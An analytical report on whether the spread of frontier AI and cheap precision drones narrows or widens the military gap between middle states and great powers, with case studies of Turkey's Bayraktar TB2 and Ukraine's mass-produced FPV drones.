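# How the spread of frontier AI affects the military power of middle states

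## The question, the terms and the competing predictions

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for very different jobs. A drone may carry a small program that recognises a tank and steers into it. An intelligence staff may run software that sifts phone intercepts and satellite pictures and proposes targets. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, can write code, find flaws in other people's software and help with planning. The United States and China lead the development of the most capable AI, so the technology might make the strongest militaries stronger still. But military technology also spreads, sometimes so cheaply that weaker countries gain the most from it. Political scientists use the term diffusion for the spread of a technology, and of the ability to use it well, from the first states that had it to others.

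Middle states here are countries such as India, Israel, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and Iran, which have substantial armies and industries but do not build the most advanced AI. The first question is whether the spread of AI brings them closer to the great powers in military strength or leaves them further behind. The second is whether it strengthens or weakens them relative to their neighbours. The two answers can differ for the same country in the same year.

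### Which states and which models

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a "middle power" is. The usual classifications mix military and material strength with regional influence, conduct in international bodies and how a country describes itself (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). People who write about AI have narrowed the term. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* defines middle powers as nations with strong institutions and industry that cannot develop frontier AI. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* uses the G20 group of large economies, minus the United States and China, as a rough proxy. Schwab and colleagues count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some say over how people deploy frontier models.

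These definitions suit questions about economics and regulation, but they fit a military question badly. Leicht's proxy includes Russia and leaves out Israel, Ukraine and Iran, which have more recent experience of AI in war than almost any other country. This report therefore uses "middle state" to mean a state with substantial armed forces and industry that cannot by itself build the most capable AI models or the chips they need. It counts Russia as a great power because of its nuclear arsenal and the size of its forces, although the best models come mostly from American and Chinese companies.

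A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some laws instead set a fixed threshold, such as the 10²⁶ computing operations during training in California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025. Schwab and colleagues place the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below the frontier by that test. A fixed threshold suits regulators, but the first definition, which changes as models improve, works better for comparing armies because military power depends on what the opponent has today.

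Unlike frontier AI, the software that guides a drone is small and specialised. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI. They separate systems that plan, reason and coordinate from narrow tools that recognise images or steer a weapon in its last seconds, but add that the boundary is blurring as general models take over specialised jobs. The distinction holds well enough for now but may not last.

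### Power against whom

Relative military power is what a state's forces can achieve against a particular opponent, so the same army can have more of it against one opponent than another. The table covers an invented middle state M, its neighbour N and a great power G. It simplifies each side's strength to one number, such as the targets it can find and hit in a day, and shows two ways AI could change the same starting position.

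| | M | N | G | M relative to N | M relative to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 10% |
| AI that rewards money and computing power | 150 | 120 | 2,000 | 125% | 7.5% |
| AI that makes cheap weapons accurate | 150 | 200 | 1,100 | 75% | 13.6% |

M's own forces improve by half in both cases, so a defence minister who looked only at them would judge both equally successful. In the middle row, M pulls ahead of its neighbour, but its power relative to G, the great power, falls by a quarter. In the bottom row, the neighbour, perhaps a poorer country that had little precise firepower before, gains more than M, while G, which already had plenty, gains hardly anything.

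A single number per army is a crude measure. M can deter G without matching it, as long as G would lose more from an attack than it would gain, and that may take far fewer than a thousand strikes a day. Becoming better at holding off a great power near home also gives a country no ability to reach that power's own territory. A hostile neighbour can itself be the great power, as Russia is for Ukraine and China is for India.

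### Weapons, models and computing power

"The spread of AI" can mean the spread of weapons that carry small AI models, of access to frontier models, or of the computing power needed to build and run those models. These spread at different speeds, and outsiders have very different chances of stopping each one.

Weapons have already spread widely. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 90 countries operate drones, and over half of them are developing or buying armed versions. The parts come largely from commercial factories, the guidance software fits on a chip aboard the aircraft, and a country that has both can go on using them whatever its supplier later decides. (Replacement parts are another matter, and a supplier can refuse those.)

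Access to frontier models can spread faster than any weapon, since a customer abroad can start using a new model on the day it goes on sale, but it can also disappear in a day. Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht (2026), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, stress this in *The AI Divide*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They explain that a state can stockpile missiles or oil but not AI, because each query to a frontier system goes to data centres that a handful of American firms control, and the US government can restrict the service. In June 2026 the government directed the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its best models, though it later lifted the restriction (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

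Middle states can fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which the developer cannot take back. These models trail the best ones, but *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes their catching up within months as the great equaliser, "for now". A middle state can therefore rent the best model or own a slightly older one, and the value of renting depends on how much the difference between them matters in use.

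Computing power, or compute, spreads slowest. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Catching up takes money, electricity and chips, and the United States limits who may buy the best chips. Several countries are building data centres at home to run foreign models, which gives them more control over their data. Winter-Levy and Leicht doubt that this ends their dependence, because the models need constant updates to stay competitive and the chips need maintenance and replacement through supply chains that the United States controls.

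Computing power matters even to a state that doesn't want to train a model. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models by having them use more computing time on each problem before answering. Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks a model fails at with little reasoning effort become possible when it has enough computing power to reason for longer. Two states with the same downloaded model may therefore have quite unequal capabilities if one can run it on a hundred thousand chips and the other on five hundred.

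A war full of cheap, clever drones is therefore weaker evidence about how AI affects the balance of power than it seems. A middle state's drones would perform just as well whether or not its government could use a frontier model, because they do not need one. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official whose ideas run through much of this debate, says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*: "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons". Old know-how, civilian parts and low prices helped drones spread, but these are largely missing when it comes to building a frontier model or a large data centre. Likewise, a country whose data centres are short of advanced chips can still fly its drones.

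The wars up to early 2026 did little to test dependence on frontier models. Winter-Levy and Leicht wrote in February 2026 that a sudden cut-off would do limited damage, because few hospitals, power grids or military systems relied on frontier AI to function. They expected the stakes to rise as more of these systems came to rely on it. Evidence about frontier access therefore has to come from areas where the models already do something states care about, and hacking is the clearest example.

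### Who predicts what

The prediction that military power will be spread more evenly rests on what Horowitz calls precise mass, meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) describes an era in which great powers, minor powers and armed groups can all field such weapons at both short and long range.

That would be a change. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, scored countries on eight technologies, including cruise missiles, submarines, satellites and guided bombs, and found a strong American lead since at least the late 1980s. They attribute this to several barriers. A state needed the means to find a target, the aircraft or ships to carry a weapon, and the weapon itself, all working together. Most of these pieces were very expensive, and only forces with highly trained people and a suitable doctrine could use them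 together effectively. Cheaper manufacturing, commercial satellites, better autonomy and the gradual spread of knowledge about guidance then lowered all these barriers.

In the Red Sea, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, fired drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 each at American warships. By Horowitz's account, the US Navy shot them down with missiles costing $2 million each, as much as 40 to 100 drones. Horowitz and Schwartz conclude that an attacker can afford to keep going even if only 10 or 20 percent of its drones get through. Comparing prices this way somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage because it leaves out the value of the ship that the missile saves. But even a rich country can run out of missiles, however sensible each shot was.

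This argument predicts less flattening than the slogan suggests. Horowitz and Kahn think that precise mass gives less powerful states new options, but that the most powerful could have the same options if they invested in them. Horowitz and Schwartz expect stealthy aircraft and submarines to keep their value, because mass and accuracy are no use against something the attacker cannot find. The argument shows that weaker states can afford to hurt strong ones, which falls well short of equality. And if nearly any country can now make accurate weapons, so can a middle state's poorer neighbours and the militias across its border, which is the bottom row of the table above. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, dispute the premise, arguing that most states would struggle to build and use advanced drones.

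Winter-Levy and Leicht predict concentration, with American and Chinese companies extending their lead in AI. Access to compute lets these companies train better models, which attract more users, and the revenue from those users pays for more compute. In earlier technological revolutions, a country behind the frontier could catch up by adopting the new methods gradually, but they think this may not be possible with AI. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly forecasts that the gap may grow for the middle powers, but warns that the leading powers will also have trouble turning AI into dominance. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a much more extreme scenario, an AI-driven boom in which American military power soars and the United States might produce 99 percent of the world's output.

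Winter-Levy and Leicht discuss military matters only briefly. They write that middle powers without AI capabilities may find their older weapons outmatched by great powers and also by smaller states and armed groups. They suggest this could happen if a great power armed a proxy with advanced tools, if an attacker stole them, or if a model somewhat behind the frontier turned out to be good enough for attack but not for defence.

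Most of their evidence concerns inputs: researchers, chips and investment. It does not show that an advantage in these wins battles, and they acknowledge that much depends on how far the best systems really outperform the second-best. They and the more hopeful writers seem to disagree mainly about this. In the Austrian institute's paper, the game is "categorically different" for countries outside the American and Chinese contest, because they can get AI that is good enough for their strategic purposes without building a frontier model. A lead in compute would matter little on the battlefield if good-enough tools mostly suffice, but it could matter a great deal if having the best tools gives a real edge, as it may when one side's hacking model faces the other side's defences. Segal also makes his forecast conditional, writing that the middle powers "will never be able to catch up" if progress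 continues to require colossal amounts of energy, compute and capital and AI begins to speed up its own development.

Others think the outcome depends on a country's capacity to adopt the technology, rather than on the weapons or the models themselves. Horowitz set out this adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He assesses a military innovation by how much money it requires, which depends on the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes something similar, and by how much the armed forces must change their training, doctrine and career paths. An innovation that requires a lot of both, like the aircraft carrier, stays with a few states. One that requires money but little reorganisation favours the rich. One that is cheap but disruptive favours young or flexible organisations over old ones attached to their traditions, and can shift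 the balance of power.

The theory predicts that middle states will differ from one another, with no general direction. If two countries bought the same drones and subscribed to the same models, the one whose officers were willing to reorganise around them would get far more out of both. In the podcast interview, Horowitz cites Prussia, which beat France in 1870 with railways, rifles and telegraphs it had not invented, and Britain, which invented the aircraft carrier but treated it as a spotter for battleships. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on a military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an institution that cannot do so to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

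Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe make a related argument in *Engines of Power* (2023). They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, used in nearly every part of an economy, and examine how an earlier one, electricity, affected the great-power militaries that adopted it. They conclude that the effects of such technologies on military strength are broad and arrive late, and that many come indirectly, through a more productive economy. The militaries that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the new technology. That favours the United States and China over smaller countries, except perhaps a few middle states with strong AI industries, such as South Korea.

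If Ding and Dafoe are right about the delay, early wars are a poor guide to the final result. Precision strike is a similar case. Horowitz and Schwartz quote the analyst Barry Watts's observation that it was still virtually an American monopoly nearly two decades after the mid-1990s. An observer at that point would have called the case for concentration proven, but ten years later the Houthis had guided weapons.

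Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment about how the slow, indirect route could matter. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and missile submarines, which depend on being hard to find, might no longer be safe. Drone wars would have provided no evidence of this change. A middle state with good drones but no share in the sensor research would fall further behind the great powers in an area it had not been watching.

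### Four worlds

The matrix that Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy published for Carnegie in October 2026 is useful because it ties part of this dispute to two observable variables. These are the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which makes four possible worlds, and they advise governments to choose a strategy with all four in mind. They write about countries in general, so the consequences for armed forces given below are inferences from the two variables.

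Fast progress with a large premium leads to what they call Chokepoint World. One company or a few build systems that nobody else can copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. Companies develop models with cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, the Anthropic model at the centre of the June 2026 order, and security agencies push to limit who gets them. A middle state could still fly its drones, but its hackers, code-breakers and planners would have inferior tools unless Washington chose to share better ones. Its military balance with a neighbour might then depend on which of them had the better patron. The three authors think the best protection for some countries is a position in the AI supply chain that the United States cannot do without.

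Judging by its name, "Tiered Access" is the world of slow progress and a large premium, where the best models remain much better than the rest and governments ration them by category of ally. A state in a lower tier is at a disadvantage, but its general staff can plan around it because the gap does not double every year. A state's military power then depends partly on its alliances. Israel and South Korea could expect to do well, while Iran could expect to gain nothing.

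"Transform or Die" describes the case where progress is fast and the premium is small. Nearly everyone can get something close to the best model within months, including neighbouring states, militias and criminal gangs. Nobody can cut off a middle state's access, so the danger is that it adapts too slowly. A force that takes five years to change its doctrine would always be preparing for tools that its enemies had already discarded. Armies with the organisational flexibility that Horowitz describes would take the lead, and some of them could be small.

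The remaining case is slow progress with a small premium, which matches "Adopt for Advantage" and is the best case for a middle state. Good models are cheap, suppliers have little leverage over their users, and there is time to train people and rewrite procedures. A well-run military could close some of the gap with a great power that had its own leading laboratories but put little effort into adopting their work. It could also pull ahead of a badly run neighbour that had the same software.

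Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy warn that their variables are not fully independent, since progress that depends on huge amounts of compute would probably be fast and would also favour the leader, and that the world may move from one quadrant to another. Applying the matrix to war is further complicated because the frontier premium may differ between tasks. It is close to zero for steering a drone into a truck, but may be very large for finding an unknown flaw in an enemy's network. A middle state can therefore be in the most favourable of the four worlds on the battlefield and in Chokepoint World in cyberspace at once, against the same opponent.

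## Turkey's armed drones

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea and Mauro Gilli gave good reasons to expect that a country like Turkey would gain little from drones. They disputed the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised economy. Building an advanced weapon, they argued, takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot borrow from its other industries, and using one takes an organisation and infrastructure that few armed forces have. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to make or bring into service surveillance drones, armed drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target to crash into).

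The Gillis wrote in The Diplomat (2016) that France spent about 15 years on long-range surveillance drones, with Israeli and European partners, before giving up in 2013 and buying the American Reaper. They added that Turkey had not yet managed to build its own version of the Predator, the Reaper's 20-year-old predecessor, and was also trying to buy the Reaper.

Gilli and Gilli (2016) also worried about the staff, infrastructure and experience that drones require. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, they estimated that a single high-end drone needs 300 to 600 skilled ground staff. Most countries also lacked communications satellites, so they could not fly a drone much beyond 100 km from its operators. Israel had used drones since the 1970s but, in their view, worked out how to exploit them fully only after performing poorly against Hezbollah in 2006. Gilli and Gilli compared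 counting the countries that own drones to counting trains without asking how much railway there is, and concluded that drones would not redistribute military power.

### How Turkey came to build the TB2

Their judgement of Turkish industry was already going out of date. Péria-Peigné (2023), in *TB2 Bayraktar*, traces that industry to 1974, when Turkey occupied northern Cyprus and the United States responded with a three-year arms embargo. Turkish governments decided never to depend so heavily on Western arms again, and required foreign companies to hand over technology or set up local production as a condition of contracts. From the mid-2000s the armed forces flew Israeli drones, and Turkish companies began to make their own, often modelled on Israeli ones. One was Baykar, a family business that began making car parts in 1984. It produced a hand-launched observation drone in 2004, won an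 army competition for a larger one in 2007, and first flew the armed TB2 in 2014.

An American refusal sped up Turkey's development of its own armed drones. Turkey asked the United States for Reaper drones in 2009 for its war with the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, and by 2012 the request had stalled in Congress, according to *Bayraktar TB-2*, a profile by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics. A former State Department official told ProPublica, for a 2022 investigation, that Washington feared human rights violations if Turkey used armed drones against Kurdish insurgents. In 2015 Selçuk Bayraktar, the son of Baykar's founder and soon to be President Erdoğan's son-in-law, showed that the TB2 could hit a target miles away with a Turkish missile.

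The TB2 is an unremarkable aircraft. By Péria-Peigné's figures, it carries less than 100 kg, cruises at 130 km/h and can in theory stay up for 27 hours. It has no satellite link, so it must remain within 150 km of its control station (ProPublica gives 185 miles, or about 300 km). Its attraction is its price, under $5 million each. The Hoover Institution cites an estimate that six TB2s with their ground equipment cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for the Reaper. According to the Middle East Forum's *The Rise and Rise of Turkish Drone Technology*, Ukraine paid $69 million for six in 2019, including ammunition. That is $11.5 million per aircraft, so more than half the bill was for things other than the drones.

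The short radio link let Turkey do without much of the infrastructure that the Gillis thought indispensable. Striking people on the far side of the world requires satellites, but Turkey's enemies were in its own south-east and just across its borders. In northern Syria its drones circled over the fighting while its jets covered them from the Turkish side. Politics also increased Turkey's reliance on drones. After the failed coup of 2016, the government dismissed almost half of the air force's 600 or so pilots, and drones helped to fill the gap. On Horowitz's theory, a force stripped of its old elite should adopt a new weapon faster. This openness was unhealthy, though, because the purge also removed several officers who had criticised the reliability of the TB2's command link.

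### The missile rules and the market they left

Turkey then found foreign customers partly because the leading maker of armed drones was reluctant to sell. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary 1987 agreement among exporters to restrict sales of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its 35 members include the United States, Russia, Turkey, India, South Korea and Ukraine, but not China, Israel or Iran. Its strictest rules apply to Category I systems, which can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all sales of these systems, which include the Reaper. ProPublica notes that the TB2's control range is just under 300 km, but its payload is small enough to keep it out of Category I at any range.

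The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 69 armed drone sales by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries from 2018 on, according to TRT World's *How Türkiye beat China and the US to become a drone leader*. Turkey made 65 percent of the sales, or about 45, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. The count excludes Israel and Iran and doesn't reflect how many drones each sale included. Max Hoffman, a former adviser to the UN and the House Armed Services Committee, told ProPublica that the Israelis, Chinese and Turks had "exploited that middle and down market that the U.S. had let go".

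The United States later reinterpreted the rules. In 2020 the Trump administration began treating slower drones, including the Reaper, as if they fell outside Category I, and in 2025 it began handling large drones much like crewed aircraft. Turkey had won its customers by then. But the regime's role is easy to overstate. The United States turned Turkey down mainly because of the Kurds, and the Reaper cost several times as much as Turkey's drones, so there would have been room for a cheaper rival even under the loosest rules.

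### Air war as hiding and finding

Many states now had armed drones, but the Gillis had also doubted that owning them would make anyone much stronger. With three co-authors, they tested this in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argue that better sensors and guided missiles made air warfare so lethal in the 1960s that a force could probably destroy whatever it could detect. Since then, in their view, air war has been a contest in which each side must hide from the enemy while trying to find it.

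An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and its signal gives away its position. A good defence therefore needs several kinds of radar and missile for different heights and distances, linked so that one unit can fire at a target another has detected. Its crews must know when to switch off and move. The attacker has the harder job. The sky has little cover and an aircraft cannot absorb much damage, so it has to avoid detection. Air forces do this with decoys that lead crews to switch on their radars, jammers that disrupt those radars, missiles that home in on their signals, and planners who know where the gaps in coverage are. Calcara and colleagues treat drones as slow aircraft in the same contest.

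"Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War" tests the view that drones are revolutionary. If that view were right, drones would get past air defences or suffer few losses, the weaker side in a war would rely on them more than the stronger, especially when close to defeat, and close combat would fade away. The paper tests these predictions on three wars that proponents of the view liked to cite, which should have favoured their case. It considers only drones weighing more than 600 kg at take-off, so its results apply to the TB2 and its Chinese rivals but not to the small drones that later became widespread at the front in Ukraine.

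### Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

In western Libya the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, backed by Turkey, fought the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had help from the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Egypt. Turkey sent Tripoli twelve TB2s between May and July 2019. Haftar's side had Pantsirs, Russian short-range air defence systems supplied by the Emirates, and within a few months it had all but cleared the TB2s from the sky. In November 2019 Turkey brought in two batteries of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles and a jamming system, KORAL. The missiles shot down Haftar's Chinese-made drones, KORAL jammed the Pantsirs' radars, and the TB2s resumed flying. In May 2020 Haftar's crews got around the jamming by turning off their radars and aiming with cameras. They brought down several more drones, but they had already lost the campaign. Tripoli had lost 22 of its 24 drones.

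Syria's civil war produced a similar pattern. Russian defences disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020. Then, in early 2020, Turkey struck the Syrian army around Idlib, close to the Turkish border, with about twenty drones. Turkish forces supported the drones by hacking Syrian soldiers' phones to find their positions and by jamming the Syrians' Russian-made air defences. The drones attacked targets or passed coordinates to the artillery. Syria then moved in short-range air defences and shot down ten Turkish drones in a few days. When Syrian soldiers stopped using mobile phones and sent their messages on paper, Turkey abruptly lost its advantage.

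The war that made the TB2 famous began on 27 September 2020, when Azerbaijan attacked to recover Nagorno-Karabakh, a region under Armenian control since the 1990s. Most of Armenia's air defences were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s and were not properly linked to each other. Azerbaijan converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes into remote-controlled decoys and flew them at the Armenian lines. When radars switched on to track the biplanes, loitering munitions and anti-radar missiles destroyed them, and Turkish jammers suppressed others. Drones wrecked around sixty air defence systems early in the war, while Armenia shot down only two TB2s. More modern Russian-made missiles and jammers later began to have an effect, but there were few of them and they came too late.

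Even in this war, Calcara and colleagues find, drones did not replace infantry. In the decisive battle, for the town of Shusha, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and up cliffs, then fought some 2,000 Armenian troops at close range in fog that kept the drones out of the fight. They also do not see the war as a case of drones helping the weaker side. Azerbaijan's defence budget was more than three times Armenia's in 2020, and it had Turkish equipment, advice and, by some accounts, Turkish commanders.

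They conclude that drones gave attackers no general advantage, did not close the gap between strong and weak, and worked when skilled crews used them with jammers, artillery and crewed aircraft. An outside power can therefore blunt a drone campaign by sending its ally air defences and skilled crews to run them.

### Did the drones change who won?

Others drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same wars. General Michael Nagata, a former head of US special operations forces, told ProPublica that in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh the TB2s "literally turned the tide of war". Richard Speier, who helped negotiate the missile regime, considered them a game changer because they let a state do on a small budget what it could not do before.

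Some of this disagreement is about words. Calcara and colleagues show that drones did not win by themselves, which few weapons do, and they grant that drones multiplied the strength of a force that used them well. Their evidence on losses is also weaker than it looks. By the figures they cite, about 16 of the 22 TB2s that Tripoli lost went down in the first half of 2020, when Tripoli was winning. Losing most of its aircraft may not be a failure for a side that wins the campaign, if the aircraft are cheap and carry no crew.

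Ethiopia, which Calcara and colleagues did not study, gives more support to the view that drones have revolutionised war. In 2021 rebels from the Tigray region were advancing on the capital, and the government had only a small, ageing fleet of Soviet-era jets. It bought drones from Turkey, China and Iran and used them against the rebels' convoys, many of which had to travel down a single paved road, and the rebels retreated north. Calcara and colleagues said the revolutionary view would predict that a government close to defeat would turn to drones and survive, as Ethiopia's did. But the rebels had little to shoot back with, so the episode also fits the theory of hiding and finding. By late February 2022 the UN had counted at least 304 civilians killed in airstrikes, 59 of them in one strike by a Turkish-made drone on a camp for displaced people.

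The war in Ukraine showed how the TB2 performs against a great power. In the invasion's first week, Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the TB2s "slow, large, low-flying, and radio-controlled" and predicted that they would lose value once Russia brought its full defences to bear (Fortune, 2022). That is roughly what happened. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) quotes a Ukrainian pilot who found the TB2s very useful against Russian columns in the first days and "almost useless" after the Russians had built up their air defences. The paper reports that Russian early-warning radars can detect a drone of this class from 126 miles away and fire-control radars from 69 miles, while the TB2 must fly much closer than that to use its light bombs.

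*Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) argues from radar engineering that being small helps drones less than people suppose. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the strength of an object's echo, so a drone with a sixteenth of a fighter's echo can still be detected half as far away as the fighter. Operators can set a radar not to filter out slow objects, and a radar on a mast, a mountain or an aircraft can detect drones that fly low.

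Advocates of cheap drones reply that a few dozen losses hardly matter at these prices. Calcara and colleagues accept some of this, but point out that the equipment a drone needs to survive in defended airspace also makes it expensive. They add that AI, which many people expect to help drone swarms attack, will also help defenders pick drones out of radar clutter. If both sides keep improving, nobody can assume that the attacker will gain more. *The "Bayraktar Trap"*, Gal's polemic against buying Turkish drones, mentions footage from June 2025 of a TB2 striking a Russian boat near Kherson, and concedes that the drone can still find gaps where defences are thin.

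Plakoudas and Sofitis point out that 2022 was Baykar's best year for sales until then, even though the TB2 disappointed in Ukraine that year. Most of the customers wanted to watch a border or strike insurgents, which the drone can do, and did not expect to fight Russia.

### The Canadian cameras

The TB2 relied on foreign parts, although Baykar presented it as entirely Turkish until Armenians began to photograph the wreckage. Investigators found a GPS receiver from the Californian company Trimble, a programmable chip from Xilinx, also Californian, an engine made in Austria by a Canadian company, and a Canadian targeting camera, the Wescam MX-15. Without a camera of that quality, the drone cannot find a target or guide a bomb onto it.

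Canada had restricted arms exports to Turkey in 2019, after a Turkish incursion into Syria. Turkey lobbied for the cameras, saying it would use them only to protect Syrian civilians and would not pass them to anyone else. Six months later they appeared over Nagorno-Karabakh, and one had a manufacturing date of June 2020. Canada suspended the export permits in October 2020 and cancelled them in 2021. Less than two weeks after the suspension, Erdoğan called Prime Minister Trudeau and put Ukraine's president, who wanted more TB2s, on the line.

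The Turkish company Aselsan had a replacement camera in service by the end of 2021. Péria-Peigné sees this as a sign of resilience, but adds that the Turkish camera performs less well and that export customers prefer to buy a foreign one separately. The German company Hensoldt supplied one version, and a Canadian research group found Wescam cameras still in use on Ukraine's TB2s in 2022. The embargo therefore made the drone somewhat worse and harder to sell, but did not stop production. Only one supplier had refused, and others were available. A joint refusal by the American, Canadian, German and Austrian companies would have been a much harder test, but it did not happen. More than two dozen members of Congress asked for a suspension of American export licences in August 2021, but US rules did not restrict most of the parts, which were ordinary commercial goods.

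### Turkey's position by 2026

DroneXL's *Turkey’s Drone Industry Faces a NATO Reality Check* (2026) puts Baykar's 2024 exports at $1.8 billion, a quarter of Turkey's $7.1 billion in defence exports that year, and describes armed drones as the gateway to other sales. Baykar relies on foreign customers, including about a dozen African states, several Central Asian states, Poland, which ordered 24 TB2 drones in 2021, and Pakistan, which flew Turkish drones against India in May 2025. The drones also earn Turkey diplomatic goodwill, but they can damage it too. Turkey was accused of taking sides when Kyrgyzstan used them in border clashes with Tajikistan in 2022.

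Turkey's newer Akıncı drone, which entered service in 2021, is larger than the TB2 and should be able to carry a cruise missile. Kızılelma, a jet with some stealth features, first flew at the end of 2022. It is meant to accompany a crewed fighter as a "loyal wingman", a role that requires AI. A ground crew steers the TB2 by radio, but a fighter pilot in combat has no attention to spare for flying a second aircraft, so software must do most of the flying.

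These projects also grew out of Washington's decision to expel Turkey from the F-35 stealth fighter programme for buying Russian S-400 air defence systems. Turkey had planned to fly the F-35, including a version for its navy. Péria-Peigné links the TB3, a sturdier TB2 for short runways, directly to the expulsion.

Turkey's drones depend less on foreign parts than they once did, but they still need some. Selçuk Bayraktar said in 2022 that 93 percent of the TB2's components were Turkish. That may well be true, but a count of components gives a processor the same weight as a bracket, so the foreign parts could still be the most important ones. Péria-Peigné reports that the Akıncı's engine was first Canadian, then Ukrainian and finally Turkish. Turkey does not make advanced chips, however, and the more its aircraft rely on AI, the more of these chips it will need, both on board and in the data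 centres that train the software.

Turkey has closed the gap with the great powers only a little. Its drones have beaten Russian-made air defences operated by weaker armies, but Russia's own defences largely stopped the TB2 from operating over Ukraine, and Turkey has no F-35s. It has clearly gained an advantage in its own region, over the PKK, in northern Syria and, through Azerbaijan, over Armenia. Some of that lead will be hard to keep because Turkey sells the same drone to many other countries.

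## Ukraine's mass-produced drones and AI guidance

Once Russian air defences had made the TB2 nearly useless over the front, Ukraine came to rely on much smaller drones that it could build at home by the million. The most important type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and steers it into a soldier, a truck or a tank several kilometres away.

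Ukraine has used mass-produced drones to hold off a great power's army, which makes it the strongest case for the view that cheap, accurate weapons narrow the gap between middle states and great powers. In July 2026 its top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia's offensive that year had failed despite a nearly two-to-one advantage in troops (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Syrsky Says Russia's 2026 Offensive Failed Despite Nearly 2-to-1 Troop Advantage*). Mykhailo Drapatyi, who held the post by December, said Ukraine had retaken over 1,200 km² during the year (UNITED24 Media, 2026, *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine’s Top General Says*). *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes him as saying that the fall came while the army was attacking on two fronts. Generals at war have an incentive to report good news, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

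### Output and casualties

The Australian Army Research Centre counted seven Ukrainian companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. *Game of drones* (2025), by the Polish government-funded think tank OSW, puts output at 2.2 million in 2024 and projects more than 4.5 million for 2025. In July 2026 President Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). A November estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for the year, in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, is consistent with Zelensky's figure.

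Nearly all these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, and headlines sometimes exaggerate them. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports the ministry's October announcement that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of almost 270 percent, not 370, and it measures deliveries rather than production. Foreign money pays for some of the drones. The EU disbursed €1.2 billion for Ukrainian drones and missiles on 7 October alone.

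Drones cause most Russian casualties, but estimates of the share vary because they measure different things. OSW attributes 70 to 80 percent of killed and wounded to drones. Britain's Ministry of Defence estimated that Russia had 415,000 soldiers killed or gravely injured in 2025, and Forces News' *Drone kills* reports that attack drones now account for as many as 80 percent. *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, claims that drones account for over 90 percent of targets hit, including equipment. In February 2026, Syrskyi gave a lower figure of up to 60 percent of "fire damage", according to ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026).

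The most detailed recent count also comes from the ministry. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) lists 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and 25 October 2026, each with a video that a government agency has checked. Units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on more drones and other equipment, which rewards good crews but also tempts them to exaggerate. Drones may also get more than their share of the credit because, unlike artillery shells, they film their own attacks.

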